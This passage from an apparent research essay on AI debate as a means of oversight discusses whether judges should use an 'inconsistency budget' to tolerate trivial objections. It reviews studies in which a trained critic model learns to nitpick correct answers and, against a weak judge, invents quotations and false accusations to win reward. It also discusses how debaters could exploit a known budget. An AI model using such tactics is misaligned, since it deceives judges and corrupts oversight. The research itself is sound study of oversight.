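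This is the closest any of the experiments comes to answering our question, and it suggests that a competent judge usually resists trivial objections. However, the judge had advantages. It could often solve the problem itself, with an accuracy of about 66% when working alone. Its instructions were also to decide only on the final answer, ignore persuasive language and be wary of Bob, who would look for flaws even in a correct solution. The finding about nitpicks comes from reading transcripts, and Kenton and colleagues don't report how many correct answers Bob's nitpicks defeated.

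Bob's other strategy, complaining about skipped steps, may be more dangerous because a true objection with some relevance could persuade a judge who would dismiss an obvious quibble. The judge found these complaints convincing, although a solution can skip a step and still reach the right answer, which was all the judge was supposed to consider. We don't know how often Bob won this way against a correct answer.

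The rewards also explain why the nitpicking persisted. Bob gets nothing if all eight votes go to Alice, but a quibble that sways one vote earns him 0.125. His standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and avoid minor issues. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later. He ended up with the same habits whether he was instructed to be an honest broker or to make the strongest case against Alice.

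Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob now relied on made-up quotations and false accusations that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was "easily swayed". These objections would have been serious if true, so they are little evidence about trivial ones. They do show that an objection's effect depends heavily on whether the judge can check it. Letting Alice reply to Bob made up for much of the judge's weakness, although the stronger judge gained nothing from her replies.

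The judge also favoured long answers, so in preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. Such a limit presumably also restricts the number of small objections a critic can raise, but it leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

### Judges that check and judges that summarise

A judge that gives in to trivial objections will reject correct answers more often once a critic joins the debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined this kind of error separately in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems, 120 visual logic puzzles and five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. One model proposed and defended an answer, another agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard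 the proposer alone.

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, where judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers at roughly the same rate. The critics seldom made up objections, and most of their mistakes were approving wrong answers. These results are evidence against the worry that criticism in itself makes judges too harsh. But the critics were free to agree with the proposer and were not rewarded in training for winning, so they had little reason to nitpick.

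In the other two pairings the critic made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues read samples of the judges' responses to see whether the judges had worked through the problem themselves. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. Such a judge seems especially vulnerable to a trivial objection, because it does not work out whether the objection affects the answer. Its overall performance didn't fall, though, perhaps because the critic was about as accurate as the judge.

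In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw any rebuttals after the critic's opening statement. A single reply can reverse the outcome in an argument system, but rebuttals rarely changed these judges' verdicts.

### What moves human judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that in early experiments with people, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' answers to reading comprehension questions. In its own experiments, judges could question the debaters between turns, including about whether an objection mattered. Debate in that format worked better than hearing from a single adviser.

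Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people and models as judges of debates on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate. The study collected 507 human judgments across five experimental conditions and more than 75,000 from models. The table gives the results for single judges and includes only models that were not instructed to hold a particular belief beforehand.

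| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

People became more accurate after a debate, but their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after hearing a single adviser. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, scored slightly below chance after the debates. The side defending the false statement must have talked it out of many correct answers. Carro and colleagues didn't sort the arguments by importance, however, so we can't tell whether trivial points or plausible falsehoods caused these errors.

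In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) changed how one side argued while keeping the facts of the case the same. They wrote 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case to gain an advantage. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

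These tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Still, people gave weight to features with little or no bearing on who was guilty, and an objector could use the same features to make a trivial objection look serious.

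Speaking order had a larger effect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In both cases, they chose the first speaker about six times in ten. The second speaker always had the last word, so Dung's saying about the last word did not hold for these judges.

Of the 242 participants who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Focusing on the evidence that matters may protect judges from distractions, though better judges may simply be more likely to look for it.

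### When judges pass over a decisive flaw

Judges also make the opposite mistake. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. For the three best judges, about 60% to 65% of errors were accepting a wrong answer, and the rest were rejecting a right one. This split depends partly on how many of the answers were wrong, so it doesn't show that the judges were more likely to misjudge a wrong answer than a right one. Some of the rejections resemble trivial objections raised by the judge itself. On competition mathematics, the judges occasionally rejected correct solutions that used unusual notation or an unusual derivation.

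In one of Kenton and colleagues' transcripts, from training without a critic, the judge misses a decisive flaw. A boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the top of a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 was still to come and would be typed first, and got 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. The judge approved Alice's solution. Its summary put letter 9 last, where Alice had put it first, and it missed that both orders were possible.

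A critic could have pointed this out, but the judge might not have been persuaded. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave Bob the correct labels during training. He learned to classify Alice's answers fairly well when his reward depended on his own classifications, but improved only slowly when it depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or its votes too noisy. A judge that is slow to change its verdict resists decisive objections as well as trivial ones.

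Models also differ in how readily they find fault. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had three models audit the same 300 solutions to science problems for shortcuts that avoid the reasoning the problem is meant to test. Claude flagged 25.8% of the solutions and Gemini 26.4%, but GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%, because it responded to stricter rules by flagging more. The paper combined the models' decisions by majority vote, and most of the remaining errors were missed shortcuts, especially on problems too hard for the models to solve. Any tolerance for weak objections would therefore have to be set for each judge, since a setting that corrects an overly critical model could make a lenient one miss even more.

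## Would a tolerance parameter help a debate judge?

A judge who gives way to trivial complaints seems to need what an inconsistency budget provides, a fixed limit on how much objection to overlook. The rule would work as follows:

1. Before the debate, whoever runs it chooses a budget β.
2. The judge lists the arguments in the transcript, records which attacks which, and gives each attack a weight.
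3. The judge upholds the claim if its minimum budget is at most β, and otherwise rejects it.

The debater defending the claim can name the attacks to disregard. The judge can then add up their weights, check that the total is within the budget β, and run the grounded loop with the remaining attacks. This way the judge doesn't have to search for the minimum budget, which can be very hard to compute. In the earlier five-argument bridge example, the defender would name the two lightest attacks and win at any β of 3 or more.

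No published work appears to propose or test this rule for a debate judge, so the case for it is inferred from the formal theory. Several systems come close. Bistarelli and colleagues mention trolls in debates as a reason to tolerate some conflict, but their system has no judge. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compares model judges with a graded semantics, which has no budget. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) instructs an AI writing agent to admit a point only if its probability score reaches a threshold between 0.33 and 0.67. The agent sets the threshold once per document, according to how much rigour the user wants, and may not adjust it to admit a particular number of points. This tolerance is fixed in advance, but it applies to each point separately and does not limit the total left out.

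In the closest test, Han and colleagues gave a language model the same arguments, scores and starting estimate that their formula used, and asked it for a verdict. The model was right 75.07% of the time and the formula 78.41%, which is some reason to use a rule to combine the arguments. But the formula helped mainly in uncertain cases. When the starting estimate was at least 80% confident, the formula corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Many of the questions were also about who had won a debate or changed someone's mind, so the accuracy figures partly measure how well each method predicts persuasion.

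The proposed rule depends on five assumptions, and some are much more plausible than others.

### Weights must follow consequences

Suppose a proof contains two single-character mistakes. It misspells Cauchy as "Cauchey", and it expands (a − b)² as a² + 2ab + b² instead of a² − 2ab + b². The misspelling doesn't affect the argument, but the wrong sign may invalidate every later line that uses the expansion. A judge should therefore weigh an objection by how much it would weaken the claim if correct, not by the size of the mistake. One way to test this is to correct the mistake and see whether the conclusion still follows.

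That test can take a lot of work. The wrong sign would be harmless if the proof used the expansion only where b is 0, or if the next line restored the minus sign. To find out, the judge may have to trace much of the proof, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. The debaters could do the tracing instead. Either the objector would have to point to a later line that fails, or the defender would have to supply a corrected version that reaches the same conclusion. The judge would then check only that line or that correction.

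*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well people can assign such weights. It collects 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Raters scored each critique's centrality (how much the disputed point matters to the text) and its strength (how successfully the critique attacks that point). "Cauchey" would presumably get a strength near 1 and a centrality near 0. The product of the two scores behaves much like the weight of an attack.

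Cooper and colleagues advise against using the centrality or strength score alone, because raters divide the same judgement between the two differently. For one critique of approval voting, one rater gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products of their scores are almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.32. But two other raters' scores give products of 0.28 and 0.21, so a budget of 0.25 would cover the critique for only one of the four raters.

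A judge would also need to convert these products before adding them. If we read each product as the chance that the critique refutes the text, we can use the logarithmic weights introduced earlier for independent objections. A product of 0.01 then gives a weight of about 0.01, and 0.34 gives 0.42. A product of 1 gives an infinite weight, so no budget could cover an objection that certainly refutes the claim, which is what we want.

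Models can get the weights badly wrong. One text in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is poor because the premise is only about what she believes. Three human raters gave it a strength between 0 and 0.1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. With a weight like that, the objection would defeat the claim under most budgets if the proposed rule were used. The best model in the comparison, GPT-5, had a weighted error rate of 0.080 when ranking critiques of the same text, against 0.173 for random guessing. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

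### Is one objection easier to judge than the whole case?

A tolerance parameter helps a judge who faces twenty objections, because it keeps a running total and a record of what the judge chose to overlook. It is unnecessary for a single objection, since a judge who can tell that a wrong date doesn't matter can simply ignore it. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* includes a prompt for judges to determine the relative importance of each core argument, and weights would turn that instruction into numbers that others could inspect.

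The rule is even more useful if a judge can weigh single objections reliably but tends to misjudge the whole case. Cooper and colleagues defend a similar thesis about philosophy. They think arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially alongside the arguments already made. One of their examples is the objection that utilitarianism struggles with infinite amounts of welfare. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that this objection hardly matters if a utilitarian has limited the theory to finite cases. The support for the thesis is mostly informal. For instance, philosophers have settled few of their large disputes but often agree with their opponents about which arguments are important.

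Some systems already use local verdicts. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an adjudicator scores each challenge and its rebuttal for logic and ethics, without seeing the debaters' personas, and then rules for the challenge, the rebuttal or neither. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires every critique to include a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a verifier can check with limited effort. For the wrong sign, a simple witness is to set a and b to 1, which makes (a − b)² equal 0 while the faulty expansion gives 4. The misspelling has a witness too, since anyone can look up the name. Such a witness shows that an objection is true, but the judge would need another to show that it matters.

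The debaters could also argue about the weight. If the objector proposes 6 and the defender proposes 1, that disagreement can become a smaller debate, much like an argument that attacks an attack. The debaters can then dispute the weights in the smaller debate too, so the judge has to stop the process at some depth and decide.

A more basic weakness of weighing objections one at a time is that it can miss how they combine. A wrong date on the bridge report matters little if the inspector's signed log survives, and a missing log matters little if the report is in order. But if the date is wrong and the log is missing, there may be no good evidence that the inspection took place last month. Giving each objection a weight of 1 cannot represent this combined effect. The objector could add a third objection that joins the two facts and has a weight of 9, but only if they notice the connection.

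Careful weighing is also slow. Cooper and colleagues report that rating a short text and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes, so weighing twenty objections could take a human judge 100 minutes to five hours.

### The burden of proof

If the transcript and weights stay the same, raising β can turn rejections into acceptances but not the reverse, so the rule favours whoever makes the claim. The claim also benefits from weak replies, as with the blurred photograph, so a judge who adopted the rule would probably want to require strong defence as well.

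This bias is useful only if wrongful rejections make up a large share of a judge's errors. For the best judges in *SLMJury*, wrongful acceptances were already more common, and an imperfect tolerance would add to them.

The two errors also have different consequences. Elasky and colleagues note that in training, accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. This suggests putting the burden of proof on the claim and keeping β small. But if the claim is a warning, such as that a program has a dangerous security hole, wrongly rejecting it may be worse, and a larger β makes sense. So the choice of β depends on how people will use the verdict as well as on the objections.

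If two debaters defend rival answers, the rule can uphold both answers. In the house example, a judge with a β of 10 would endorse both buying and not buying. The judge would do better to choose the answer with the smaller minimum budget, following the ranking of Dunne and colleagues. This treats both sides alike and requires no β. A fixed β fits debates in which one side proposes an answer and the other looks for flaws.

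### Small allowances at many subclaims

Suppose the safety of the bridge depends on twenty subclaims, one for each girder, and a judge hears a separate debate about each. If the judge allows one flaw of weight 1 in each debate, the bridge can pass with flaws of total weight 20. If each girder's safety depends on twenty measurements, with an allowance of 1 for each, the total rises to 400. Under one shared budget of 1, the judge could allow only one such flaw in the whole case.

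The difference matters because small risks accumulate, as the inspectors' independent slips did. If a weight of 1 stands for an independent 1% chance that a girder is unsafe, the risk for the whole bridge is about 18%, but a judge in any one debate would see only the 1%.

But a shared budget is harder to apply, because an AI debate follows one path through the tree of arguments. The judge may hear about one girder and never learn about the other nineteen, and a flaw of weight 1 in that girder fits a local allowance and a shared budget equally well. One remedy, borrowed from the debate about counting primes, would have the defender declare a total for the whole case and for each branch. The objector would choose a branch whose total is too low, and they would continue down the tree until the judge could check one figure. In a tree, each total in the minimum budget recursion is calculated from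 the ones below it, so a false total at the top implies a false figure or a wrong calculation somewhere below.

Dividing the shared budget in advance is simpler but cruder. If each girder gets 0.05, a single slip of weight 1 exceeds its girder's share and the bridge is rejected, even though the total is within the budget of 1.

### Debaters who know the budget

If a defender knows that β is 5, training may teach it to leave in flaws that weigh just under 5, especially if fixing them takes effort. Both sides can also gain by splitting or merging objections, as we saw when comparing sums with maximums. Some existing procedures might limit such splitting and merging. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), a judge divides each critique into separate demands and labels each one answered, conceded, partly addressed or dropped. In *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), a reviewer of criticisms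 of scientific papers can downgrade, merge or reject a concern. But debaters could influence these judgements too. The organisers could also have the judge assign weights before learning β, and draw β at random for each debate. If β were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, a claim with a minimum budget of 3 would pass 70% of the time. Each further unit of flaws would lower its chances by ten percentage points, so the defender could never count on having a flaw forgiven.

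### Arguments that leave room for error

Another approach is to require arguments that small errors cannot overturn. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes this a formal condition. Its main target is obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can find. For example, Alice claims that a huge number is prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal any factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but he can't tell which. An inconsistency budget doesn't help him, because if the judge counts only objections to particular subclaims, Bob has none to make and Alice's claim has a minimum budget of 0.

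In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the error. Each round works roughly like this:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice gains if she has correctly identified the direction of a real error, and Bob loses the same amount.

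In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates as the standard. If one of many subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can assign a little doubt to each. Alice then can't find a subclaim where his estimate is far off.

An honest Alice needs her argument to be stable. Suppose a claim has q subclaims and some agreed rule, such as a majority vote, for combining their answers. The breakdown is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε greater than 0: whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of differing from the truth, the combined answer has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The errors may be correlated in any way. (The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to a mistake in the main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

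A small ρ means the conclusion doesn't depend on slight errors in the estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose 66 of 99 studies do. To overturn the majority, 17 of those 66 must be faulty. If we pick the 17 at random, each of the 66 has about a 26% chance of being picked, so ρ is 66/17, or roughly 4.

We can compare this with an inconsistency budget by letting each faulty study attack the claim with weight 1. The next table shows ρ and the largest budget that still gives the right verdict.

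| Claim | Largest correct β | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies support the drug: 66 of 99 do | 16 | about 4 |
| Most studies support the drug: 50 of 99 do | 0 | 50 |
| A theorem holds by a proof with 20 steps, all necessary | 0 | 20 |

In these examples, the structure of the claim determines the budget. A majority of 66 studies can lose 16 and remain a majority, so a judge should overlook up to 16 faulty ones, while a majority of 50 can't lose any. This seems a better basis for β than a general feeling about how much inconsistency is tolerable, but few other arguments have a structure this clear.

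A budget lets the judge uphold a claim despite a known flaw, while stability limits how far unknown flaws can affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can still win on average against false claims when Alice's argument is unstable. But an honest Alice may lose if she has only an unstable argument for a true claim. An overgenerous budget leads to the opposite error, letting false claims through.

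*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob object that Alice's argument is unstable. Alice breaks down the claim and answers every subclaim. If Bob shows that ρ is above an agreed limit, he wins at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the subclaims combine, and the debate moves to that one. If Alice falsely claims a majority by vouching for 66 studies, at least 17 of her answers are wrong, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking a wrong one. If she vouches for only 50, there may be just one wrong answer, which would lower his chance to one in fifty.

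Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a false claim shrinks with each level of the debate. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, it is only 1 in 64, so the judge has to run the debate many times. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. In their protocol, Alice also loses a debate if she vouches for a faulty study and Bob happens to pick it, even if the majority is on her side. One doubtful study matters less in prover-estimator debate, because Bob can give it a low probability without much effect on the majority.

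### Proofs should have a budget of zero

A proof with an invalid step doesn't prove its theorem, so a judge of proofs should set the inconsistency budget β to 0. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could separate mathematical claims from those that rest on uncertain evidence. They would require proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify for the mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

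With a β of 0, however, any attack of positive weight defeats the proof, including one about the spelling of "Cauchey", so the judge must not count the misspelling as an attack. An objection to a proof should count only if it identifies an inference that doesn't follow or a premise that isn't established. Deciding which objections count again requires the judgement that we earlier worried about hiding in the construction of the argument system, but for proofs, whether an objection identifies such a flaw has a definite answer.

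The judge must also be clear about what the claim is. A wrong sign refutes the claim that a written proof is valid, but not the theorem, which may have another proof. The author can also submit a corrected version. If the claim is only that a final answer is right, as in the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues, a skipped step raises some doubt but doesn't refute the claim, so a positive β could be reasonable.

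### An experiment to test the rule

A good test would use work that researchers can check independently, such as programs with thorough tests or mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers would plant trivial and decisive flaws in it and have critics raise them. The trivial flaws could be misspelt names or wrong dates in comments, and the decisive ones wrong signs that change the result. Each row of the table isolates a different way the rule could fail.

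| Solution | Planted flaws | Right verdict | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | one trivial | uphold | whether β prevents a wrongful rejection |
| Correct | twenty trivial | uphold | whether adding the weights is too harsh |
| Wrong | one decisive | reject | whether the judge gives the flaw enough weight |
| Wrong | one decisive, with a feeble reply | reject | whether a weak reply saves a wrong answer |
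| Wrong | one decisive among twenty trivial | reject | whether the judge overlooks the flaw that matters |

The judge would give one verdict before the debate and another after it, to show what the debate changed. It would then weigh every attack without knowing the budget β or which flaws the researchers had planted. The researchers could apply budgets of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 to the same weights without running any more debates. With 400 solutions in each row, an error rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

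The results should show, for every β, how often the rule rejects correct solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones. Overall accuracy could hide a failure, since a judge who accepted every solution would be right 80% of the time if 80% of the solutions were correct. The researchers should choose the best β on half of the problems and report its performance on the other half.

They would also need several comparisons. The most important is with a judge who is told to ignore objections that don't affect the answer and then gives an ordinary verdict. If that judge does equally well, the benefit comes from considering whether objections affect the answer, and the budget adds nothing. Comparisons with a per-attack threshold and a graded score with a cut-off, both using the same weights, would show whether adding up the weights is the right way to combine them.

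The test should also vary the critics' instructions, with some told to attack the answer and others allowed to agree with it, because a critic who must attack a flawless solution can raise only trivial or false objections. Carro and colleagues forbade their debaters to concede, whereas Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree with the answer.

A second stage would train the debaters under the rule. One group would face a known, fixed β, and another a β that changed at random. The researchers would then retest the judge on the original planted flaws. If the judge still weighed those correctly but accepted more and more wrong answers from the group with the fixed β, the debaters would have learned to exploit the budget.
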